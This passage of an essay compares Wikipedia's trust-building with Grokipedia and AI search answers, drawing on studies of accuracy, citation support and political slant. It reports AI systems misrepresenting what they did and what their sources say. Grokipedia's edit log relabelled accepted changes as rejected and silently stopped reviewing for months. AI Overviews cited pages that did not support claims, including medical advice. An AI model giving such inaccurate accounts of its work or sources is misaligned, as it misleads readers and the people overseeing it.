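A language model may help to check an article even if it can't be trusted to write one, because a wrong warning takes only a few minutes of an editor's time and never reaches readers. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares sentences with the sources they cite, though Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. SIDE, the earlier system that suggests better references, does a similar job.

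The best measurements are for CLAIRE, a Stanford system that looks for contradictions between Wikipedia articles (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*). It takes one factual statement, searches the rest of Wikipedia for relevant passages, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them conflict with it. It then scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1 and shows an editor the evidence. In one case, an article gave 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a dukedom, while a table elsewhere dated the dukedom's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

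The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 statements drawn at random from the English edition. It flagged 44 as possible contradictions, and people confirmed 23. So at least 3.3 percent of statements contradicted something else on Wikipedia, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. The true figure may be higher, since CLAIRE misses some contradictions. In a larger collection of statements from important articles, over half of the contradictions were about numbers, and many of those numbers differed by one, often in a date. McHenry found the same kind of error inside one article in 2004, and editors still make it between articles, where it is harder to see.

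Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were wrong, so the researchers want a person to decide. On a harder test set, CLAIRE's AUROC was 75.1 percent, which means it would score a randomly chosen contradicted statement higher than a randomly chosen uncontradicted one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. Newer models would probably do better.

Semnani and colleagues also asked eight experienced editors to look for contradictions for half an hour with CLAIRE and half an hour without it, in different articles. The editors found 64.7 percent more contradictions with CLAIRE. The sample was small, and the gain may be smaller on an ordinary page because the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions. When two articles disagree, an editor must still consult a source to learn which is right, and CLAIRE can't detect a mistake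 that both articles repeat.

Wiki Education's students found AI useful in similar ways. In 102 survey responses from seven classes, 87 percent said it had helped, mostly with finding sources, spotting gaps or checking a draft against the requirements. The survey recorded the students' opinions and did not assess their articles.

Editors have been less welcoming of AI that would address newcomers or readers directly. In August 2025 Wales suggested that ChatGPT could give feedback to people whose drafts reviewers had rejected. Editors rejected the idea after his sample feedback misdescribed Wikipedia's policies and recommended sources that don't exist, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025). By June 2026 he was proposing a smaller role for AI. He told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust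 it enough", but that agents could alert editors to obscure news they might otherwise miss (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation had met the same resistance in June 2025, when it planned to show some mobile readers AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. It wanted to make difficult articles easier to understand. The need was real, since researchers had found Wikipedia's medical articles accurate but hard to read. Editors objected that the summaries would put unchecked machine text in the most prominent place on the page and damage the trust volunteers had built over two decades. The Foundation halted the trial, so nobody learned whether the summaries would have helped readers or how many errors they would have contained.

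## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by a language model

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, five months before the English Wikipedia banned machine-written articles. It opened with 885,279 entries, about an eighth as many as the English Wikipedia. Grok, the language model behind xAI's chatbot, writes and revises the entries, and people cannot edit them. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and he promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

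Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". xAI has disclosed little else about its method. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) saw the project more as a return to an older model than as a successor to Wikipedia.

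### Correcting an article

Take again the reader who believes that a bridge opened in 1932, not 1931. On Grokipedia the reader can't change the year directly, but highlights "1931", clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form with a summary of the change and, optionally, new text and sources, as *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* describes. The suggestion joins a public log on the article's page, marked "in review". Grok approves or rejects it, and makes the change if it has approved it. In the first months this took about three minutes in the median case. (At launch readers could not suggest anything. xAI added the form a few weeks later, in version 0.2.)

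| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the text | Nearly anyone | Grok |
| When readers see a change | Immediately | After Grok approves it |
| How to contest a decision | Revert it, or argue on the talk page | Submit another suggestion |
| What readers can inspect | Every version, who made it, and the arguments about it | Suggestions, and what Grok decided |
| Who sets the rules | Mostly editors, by consensus | xAI |

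The log, which shows the changes readers suggested and whether they were accepted, has proved unreliable. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found signs of a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March 2026. Afterwards the software could no longer find many of the passages that readers had highlighted, and it relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales listed nine of ten accepted changes as rejected, although the article appeared to contain them.

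DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found almost no decisions after 25 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several from readers who wanted the SpaceX article to mention the company's stock market flotation in June. The researchers also checked whether Grok was still changing articles unannounced. On Wikipedia they could have used the edit history, but for Grokipedia they compared copies of about 480 pages in a web archive. They found no changes to the text.

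Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking some entries and processing suggestions. For five months, though, readers who found a false statement had no way to get it corrected.

### The launch version

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 of Grokipedia's original entries within three days of the launch and matched them by title with that week's English Wikipedia. Of these entries, 56 percent carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence, which permits copying.

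To measure how closely the texts matched, the researchers cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two passages, their similarity is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. The entries with a notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77.

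A score of 0.90 doesn't mean that nine words in ten are the same. A score of 0.77 is weak evidence of copying, because articles that another language model wrote from memory for Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026) also scored 0.77 against Wikipedia on a similar measure. Shared wording is better evidence. On a scale based on the words two texts have in common, Grokipedia scored 0.49 and the articles written from memory 0.26. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found passages that matched word for word, some in entries without the notice. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

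Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok more often rewrote pages with many references or recent reverts, which suggest a dispute. Of 2,056 entries on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93 percent lacked the notice. Musk's complaint had been about subjects like these, so one would expect the two encyclopedias to differ on them.

### Whose list of bad sources?

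At launch, Grokipedia's articles were mostly longer than Wikipedia's and cited about twice as many sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked those sources against Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings. Sources rated "generally reliable" supplied 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's. Sources rated "generally unreliable" supplied 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

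The obvious objection is that Wikipedia was bound to do well by its own ratings, since its editors remove sources they have rated badly. Musk also rejects the judgement behind the ratings, so a supporter of Grokipedia could take a low score as a sign of success.

Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore used a second yardstick, a set of scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had built by combining several expert ratings of news sites. Sites scoring 0.6 or more supplied 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. The gap is narrower than on Wikipedia's own list but in the same direction. At the bottom of the scale, sites scoring below 0.2 had three times as large a share on Grokipedia. That share was still only 0.03 percent, or 12,522 citations, which makes Stormfront roughly one citation in a million. Neither yardstick covers most of the sources, and a count can't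 distinguish an article that relies on Stormfront from one that describes it. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected with Wikipedia's host, but did this research independently.)

More strangely, Grokipedia cited Grok. The researchers found 1,050 links to conversations that people had had with the chatbot and shared publicly. One conversation, cited for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Wikipedia could cite newspapers for the Brazilian aardvark only after they had repeated it, but here one company's model supplied both the claim and the source.

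### Sources a year later

Some of the launch findings are now out of date. Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians averaged about 15,500 words in the first version and 6,500 by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026). *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, all collected in September 2026. Grokipedia's articles were still slightly longer but had fewer citations, an average of 258 against Wikipedia's 337. Wikipedia's editors have worked hardest on pages like these, so Grokipedia may still cite more sources on obscure subjects.

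The researchers had an AI model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. A second model agreed with it on 82 percent of a test sample. News reports made up 43.5 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 percent of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. Grokipedia had 4.9 times Wikipedia's share of user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, and 2.7 times its share of publications from think tanks and campaigning organisations.

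Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's. Different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work cited, so they counted a scholarly book scanned by Google as scholarship. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Classifying the work is better for this purpose, though it doesn't show whether a source is right or supports the sentence that cites it.

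### Biographies of politicians

Musk's main charge against Wikipedia was political bias, and several researchers have tested whether Grokipedia is less biased. An early comparison by Eibl and colleagues, summarised by Vlahos and colleagues, covered only six pairs of articles. It found that both encyclopedias leaned left, though Grokipedia did so somewhat less.

Vlahos and colleagues compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, they rated 70 percent of Wikipedia's articles and 61 percent of Grokipedia's as neutral. All four rated more of Wikipedia's articles neutral, though for Grok the difference was only 4 percentage points. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from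 economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's showed a weaker tilt towards politicians from parties that favour gay rights and immigration.

The researchers gave the models a definition of neutrality taken largely from Wikipedia's policy, which might have skewed the result. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. A more serious weakness is that nobody compared the ratings with human ones, and the models' ratings of bias varied widely. DeepSeek rated 87 percent of all the articles neutral, and Claude 25 percent.

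In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians, 1,162 in February and 1,614 in November 2026. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In February, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans, but for only 53 percent of Democrats.

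For 1,022 politicians the researchers also had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two encyclopedias fits a simple line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A conservative at +0.5 therefore moves 0.18 to the right, and a liberal at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the gap between left and right without favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. The gap does widen, but unevenly. By the same formula, a politician in the exact middle moves right, and only those below about −0.3 move left.

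The program also can't distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions at length. Some of Grokipedia's sentences do look partisan. Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". But if Grokipedia just says more about what politicians believe, it would look more polarised without being less fair.

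### How accurate is it?

Whether an article is slanted does not determine whether it is accurate. Saeed and Razniewski ran the broadest direct test of accuracy, using 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects in early 2026. An AI model extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia article and checked them first against Wikipedia, then against 133 vetted websites other than Wikipedia. The researchers did the same for LLMpedia, their own encyclopedia, which the small model GPT-5-mini had written from memory.

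| Checked against | Encyclopedia | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia | LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Other websites | Grokipedia | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| Other websites | LLMpedia | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

Outright contradictions were rare, but they add up in long articles. An article with 200 checkable claims, 1.8 percent of them false, contains three or four errors. LLMpedia's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its articles were less than a third as long, and the main facts about a subject are the easiest to confirm. The checking model may also have reported too many contradictions. When a person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on claims checked against Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, the number of contradictions fell from 33 to 24.

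The test didn't score Wikipedia, so it can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. Wikipedia would have scored perfectly in the first comparison, because it would have been compared with itself, but not in the second.

People who check their own entries find errors that others could not catch by searching the web. In late 2026, Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in his 5,600-word biography, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. He judged that Grok had invented only seven of them outright. A second Grokipedia article attributed his journalism career to a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. His 700-word Wikipedia biography had no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work.

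Larry Sanger, who checked his own entry soon after the launch, traced several mistakes to bad sources that Grok had used uncritically (Sanger, in *Grokipedia*). DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her original entry contained a false claim, also taken from an unreliable source, that her team had censored 22 million tweets. These are three people's experiences, two of them with the first version, but they suggest that the choice of sources affects accuracy as well as political slant.

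### The case for Grokipedia

Grokipedia grew from 885,000 articles to over 6 million in nine months. The English Wikipedia is only somewhat larger after more than 25 years. DiResta and Robertson, who are otherwise critical, say many of Grokipedia's articles are thorough and well structured. Adair would give its prose a D, but he thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from its skill at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

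Grokipedia has far fewer readers than its number of articles might suggest. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, when Wikipedia was getting hundreds of millions of page views a day. Grokipedia's own counter shows 83 million views of its Barack Obama article since the launch, which is hard to reconcile with Similarweb's estimate unless many of those views came from programs. Grokipedia also doesn't seem to have drawn people away from Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart gained views and human edits after the launch.

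Speed is an advantage for someone in Seigenthaler's position. A complaint on an obscure Wikipedia page may go unnoticed for months, whereas Grok used to answer within minutes on any page. Before the halt, it approved about three-quarters of factual corrections. But all of Grok's reviewing stopped on the same day, which can't happen with Wikipedia's volunteers.

The strongest argument for Grokipedia is its independence from Wikipedia's editors, who choose themselves and, according to Steinsson, have driven out many who disagreed with them. Grok has no history of disputes with other editors, and long arguments don't wear it down. Grokipedia still has some self-selected contributors, though, and 13 people made 42.6 percent of the suggestions that came from humans. Its owner, Musk, also has strong political views. To look for his influence, Koch and Posztos compared articles on 27 Republicans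 in races where his political committee had spent heavily with articles on 31 in similar races where it hadn't, and found no significant difference in slant. This is some evidence against favours to particular candidates, but it doesn't test the effect of instructions that apply to every article. xAI can revise the whole encyclopedia without persuading or blocking anyone, whereas the administrators who captured the Croatian Wikipedia spent years removing opponents and rewriting pages.

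## Will AI answers earn trust as Wikipedia did?

Grokipedia has few readers, but a great many people read machine-written answers elsewhere. Google says that more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results. Others put their questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who warn against these answers often sound like Wikipedia's critics in 2004, and since Wikipedia outlived most of that criticism, it is tempting to expect the same of AI. The argument has four steps:

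1. Many people distrusted Wikipedia in its early years, and most of them now rely on it.
2. They changed their minds for good reasons.
3. AI answers can improve in much the same way.
4. So people will stop distrusting AI answers, and they will be right to.

James Hendler, a computer scientist, drew the comparison in a talk at the University at Albany in spring 2023. Magnus, the philosopher who had planted fibs in Wikipedia, discussed it later that year in a blog post, *It took me years to write it*. Neither accepted the whole argument. Some librarians use the comparison when they teach students about generative AI. They recall that their profession once warned people against using Wikipedia and now shows them how to use it.

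Wales accepts the first two steps. His book *The Seven Rules of Trust* treats Wikipedia's rise as a blueprint for earning trust in other fields, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Wikipedia Won Our Trust. Can We Use That Model Everywhere?* (2025). But he doesn't think AI has followed it. In June 2026 he said newer models invented fewer facts but the problem was still "very, very bad", as quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

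The last step contains two predictions, that people will stop distrusting AI answers and that the answers will deserve their trust. The first could come true without the second, because people may simply get used to AI answers. Whether the answers deserve trust depends on steps 2 and 3.

### Why people changed their minds about Wikipedia

Magnus doubted step 2. He wrote that the panic about Wikipedia had largely "faded away rather than being resolved", as people came to accept the site as not all that bad. People might get used to false statements from AI in the same way, without anyone fixing the problem. His experiments give some support to his account of Wikipedia, because editors caught his fibs about as often in the second test as they had 15 years earlier, when the site's reputation was much worse.

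Hendler answered that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to meet at least some of the worries, so lower standards were not the whole explanation. The history of Wikipedia's rules supports this. Editors wrote a strict policy on living people, began rating sources, and added footnotes to many of the sentences that needed them. Those changes improved sourcing a lot but did much less about plausible inventions on pages that get little attention, so Hendler and Magnus are each right about part of what happened.

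Teachers' accounts suggest another explanation. Diana Park, a science librarian at Oregon State University, told *Scientific American* for *Wikipedia at 25* that instructors often used to say "Don't use Wikipedia." Some later encouraged students to use it to find sources and then read those sources themselves. Others had students write for it. Jennifer Glass, a biogeochemist at Georgia Tech, has done this since 2018 and says it teaches students to check their own writing line by line.

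These teachers had found uses for Wikipedia that suited its faults. They had not decided that it was fit to cite in an essay, which is what Sanger's sceptical academics had cared about. Magnus similarly thinks it is a perfectly good source when little depends on the answer, but not one to consult "if your life were on the line". Their trust is limited and depends on being able to check what Wikipedia says, and a footnote helps a student do that only if it leads somewhere useful.

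Wikipedia also benefited as its rivals' reputations declined. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Wales says it went from "kind of a joke to one of the few things people trust" during a period when trust in the media collapsed. *From distrust to celebration, Wikipedia's reputation is changing yet again*, in the Canadian student newspaper the Martlet, makes the same point from a reader's side. Its writer's schoolteachers had warned that any fool could post on Wikipedia, but by now fools were posting everywhere else too. The decline of the alternatives is a sensible reason to prefer Wikipedia, but it isn't evidence that Wikipedia got better.

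All this evidence is anecdotal. Journalists chose whom to interview, and Park and Glass both teach with Wikipedia. A survey of teachers with the same questions in 2005 and 2025 would be far more useful. Step 2 is probably true on the whole, though many people's good reasons were reasons to use Wikipedia carefully.

### Are AI answers getting more accurate?

The best-known evidence against AI answers is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published an assessment of how AI assistants answered questions about the news. EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. Google's Gemini did worst, with a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers. The report also found that the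 assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since a study earlier that year.

Newer tests mostly find better answers. Oumi, an AI start-up, checked Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85 percent were correct with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes".

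Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable. The most common faults were presenting old information as current and giving the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

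Chatbots also did well on questions designed to mislead them. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot spotted the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots avoided the false stories better than the search engines did, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

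Step 3 therefore looks sound on accuracy. Wikipedia's early defenders would have welcomed a drop in its error rate from 15 to 9 percent between two versions.

### Do the citations support the answers?

Checkability has not kept up. In Oumi's test, readers could not confirm 37 percent of the correct answers from the linked pages when Google used Gemini 2, and 56 percent when it used Gemini 3. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rates gives the share of all answers that were both correct and confirmed by their links:

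- Gemini 2: 0.85 × 0.63 = 54 percent
- Gemini 3: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40 percent

Google's answers were right more often, but a reader who clicked on the links was less likely to find out that they were right.

Three studies have measured the problem on a larger scale. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches over 40 days and split them into single claims. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models that can search the web 11,200 questions from specialist online forums. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions.

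| Test | Items checked | Not supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations from ten models | 30.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | about 43% |

The results differ so much partly because the questions and methods differed. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation, so a page that answered one exactly would be hard to find. In the first test, the cited pages conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 percent, based on the text that the researchers' software could retrieve. In the third, a program judged whether each page supported the statement. When people rechecked 100 of its verdicts, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those the program had missed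 support. The reported result includes a correction for these errors and would have been worse without it.

In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice. Another fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews cited sources least often on high-risk questions, where 17.6 percent had none, compared with 6.4 percent on low-risk questions.

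Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against checklists written by doctors. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. The completeness score is less serious than it looks, because an overview of about 280 words could not cover everything on a doctor's list. More worryingly, where the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of the overviews made it.

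The accuracy of these overviews had no relation to how well their citations supported them. Xu and colleagues likewise found that an overview citing better sources was not much more likely to represent them faithfully. In tests by Seo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for only 8.0 percent of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misrepresented the source in only 12.3 percent of its citations, but 30.1 percent of its sources were unsuitable, often blogs.

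Models from the same company had similar faults, which suggests that the company's search system matters more than the model's ability. The sample included only five companies, so the two effects are hard to separate, and stronger models have since replaced those tested. But the results don't suggest that better answers automatically come with better citations.

None of the three groups applied its procedure to Wikipedia's articles, and Wikipedia has plenty of bad footnotes. Still, the advice that led teachers to accept Wikipedia, to use it to find sources, works much less well for AI answers when between one in nine and four in ten of their citations don't support the text.

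### Corrections and who sees them

Ian Ramjohn, an ecologist who now works for Wiki Education, first edited Wikipedia in 2004. Its information about the government of Trinidad and Tobago, where he is from, was ten years out of date, and he corrected it in minutes. Everyone who read the page afterwards saw his correction. Someone who corrects a chatbot may get an apology and a better answer, but the next person to ask will probably get the same wrong answer.

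A published correction may not help either. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and more than one gave misinformation both before and after it published its fact checks. Heather Ford, an Australian media scholar, has discussed the case of Brian Hood, a mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Hood was worse off than Seigenthaler in one respect, because there was no page that a stranger could correct.

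AI companies can fairly reply that their assistants now search the web before answering many questions, so a correction to a Wikipedia article or a news report can reach everyone who asks afterward. A company can also fix a fault for all its users at once, while Wikipedia's editors must repair each page. But search still relies on people to correct the sources, and only the company can fix the assistant itself.

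Very few readers click on Wikipedia's citations, so the usefulness of those citations also depends on the small number of people who check them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. But even if chatbot users do check more often, each is checking an answer that perhaps nobody else will see. When a Wikipedia editor checks a footnote and removes a false sentence, every later reader benefits.

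### Records, repeated errors and control

Wikipedia's edit history let McHenry find out how the Hamilton article had gone wrong, and let Brandt trace the man who had written the lies about Seigenthaler. AI answers have no public equivalent, so a user can't see the answers a chatbot gave other people, or what has changed in it since.

*Britannica* had no public edit history either, and people trusted it for two centuries. But it had named contributors and printed editions that anyone could compare. Outsiders can build a rough history of an AI's answers by asking the same questions repeatedly and saving the responses. Full Fact did this and found that a chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next. It also wants independent auditors to have access to the companies' systems, which would be better still. A test of 22 questions can show that answers change, but readers can't use it to check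 whether the answer on their screen is wrong.

A fault in one model can also appear in answers to millions of people on thousands of subjects, whereas a Wikipedia editor who misunderstands a source usually damages only a few pages. But the models don't all make the same mistakes. The share of misrepresented sources in Seo and colleagues' test ranged from 12.3 to 44.9 percent, so a careful person could compare two companies' answers.

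Comparing two models' answers is less useful if both draw on the same mistake. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector classified about 16 percent of 19,154 pages cited by AI systems as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and more than a quarter of the cited addresses could not be retrieved. But if the figure is roughly right, one model's error can appear on a page that another model uses as a source, much as a newspaper repeated the "Brazilian aardvark" error from Wikipedia.

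Company control is the hardest difference between AI answers and Wikipedia to dismiss. Magnus credits Wikipedia's success to its community, firm policies, complete page histories and lack of a commercial motive, and AI companies have at most one of these. DiResta stresses that anyone can read Wikipedia's rules. Xu and colleagues report that Google shows fewer overviews on politically sensitive subjects but doesn't publish its criteria. Google's caution may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check how it decides when to show an overview. Ford adds that people may trust automated answers because the process seems apolitical, which gives them less reason to ask who designed it.

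Defenders of AI companies can point out that relying on volunteers doesn't guarantee honesty, as readers of the Croatian Wikipedia found. *Britannica* was reliable even though it was a business, partly because its sales depended on its reputation. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can quickly switch to another.

Competition of this kind improves accuracy only if companies lose customers over errors. Reeves argues that most people find unreliable AI answers "good enough", and figures on use are consistent with this. The share of people who get news from chatbots rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year despite worries about accuracy, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Simon (2026) writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that audiences in nine countries still don't want AI making their news. In a 2024 interview study, summarised by the University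 of Edinburgh, not all users trusted ChatGPT as much as Google Search or Wikipedia.

Sanger noticed in 2004 that people consult sources they don't trust. If they do so for long enough and most of them come to no serious harm, their distrust may well fade in the way Magnus described. This could happen as easily with a bad AI assistant as with a good one.

### Proofs that need no trust

In mathematics, people can already rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI, the company that made it or each other. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid with a manageable number of additions and multiplications.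 The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

Language models had written both proofs, and both came with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean therefore certifies the proofs to a standard well beyond what mathematicians require of a journal article.

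These proofs are too long for any human to review. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without sleep, a person would need more than six months to finish it. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean checks the proof automatically. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but that statement is a tiny part of the whole.

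Mathematicians also still use the older method. Aaronson describes a paper with a new algorithm for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The paper's three human authors say that AI generated the main ideas and that they carefully verified the work before simplifying it. Readers of the paper rely on three people who put their names to it, much as Wikipedia's readers rely on editors who have checked the sources.

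An encyclopedia can't use Lean to establish that a bridge opened in 1932, because the date doesn't follow from any axioms and somebody has to find a document. The closest equivalent would be an answer that quotes the exact passage behind each claim, with a separate program to compare the two. This would catch the advice about keeping the child awake, which had no support in the cited pages, but it would miss a false claim from a devotional book about wartime Poland, since the claim does appear in the book. Readers would still need to know whether the source is reliable.

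### Fewer readers for the source

Editors' judgements about sources affect AI answers too, because companies train language models on Wikipedia and their assistants consult it. The assistants can therefore draw on a large, free encyclopedia that people have already checked, an advantage Wikipedia never had. But they could also damage Wikipedia, which they depend on.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views fell by about 8 percent in some months of 2025 compared with the year before. An analysis by the consulting firm Kepios, cited in Scientific American, found that average monthly visits dropped by more than a billion between 2022 and 2025. In June 2026 Wales put the fall in human traffic at 8 percent, probably repeating the foundation's figure, and called it "meaningful" but "not a disaster".

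Researchers disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that a University of Washington paper found a drop of only about 5 percent in visits from search engines. Google disputes even that measure. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since visits from search are only part of an article's traffic. There is better evidence that the overviews reduce clicks in general. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent and left users no more satisfied.

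Some Wikipedia editors were already worried about AI in 2023, when Ford and a colleague interviewed them at a conference in Singapore (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Many expected AI to fill Wikipedia with errors, but their main worry was that people who could get everything from a chatbot would have no reason to visit. Ramjohn calls language models "an existential threat" for this reason. Fewer visitors would mean fewer new editors, and errors would last longer because fewer people would see them.

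The threat is plausible, though the decline has been slow so far, and editing on the English edition has grown even as fewer people register. Most readers never edit, so losing those who only want to look up a date may do little harm. The loss would matter more on obscure pages, where a mistake may remain for years until someone who knows better visits. If that person reads a chatbot's summary of the page instead, they may notice the mistake but have no obvious place to correct it.

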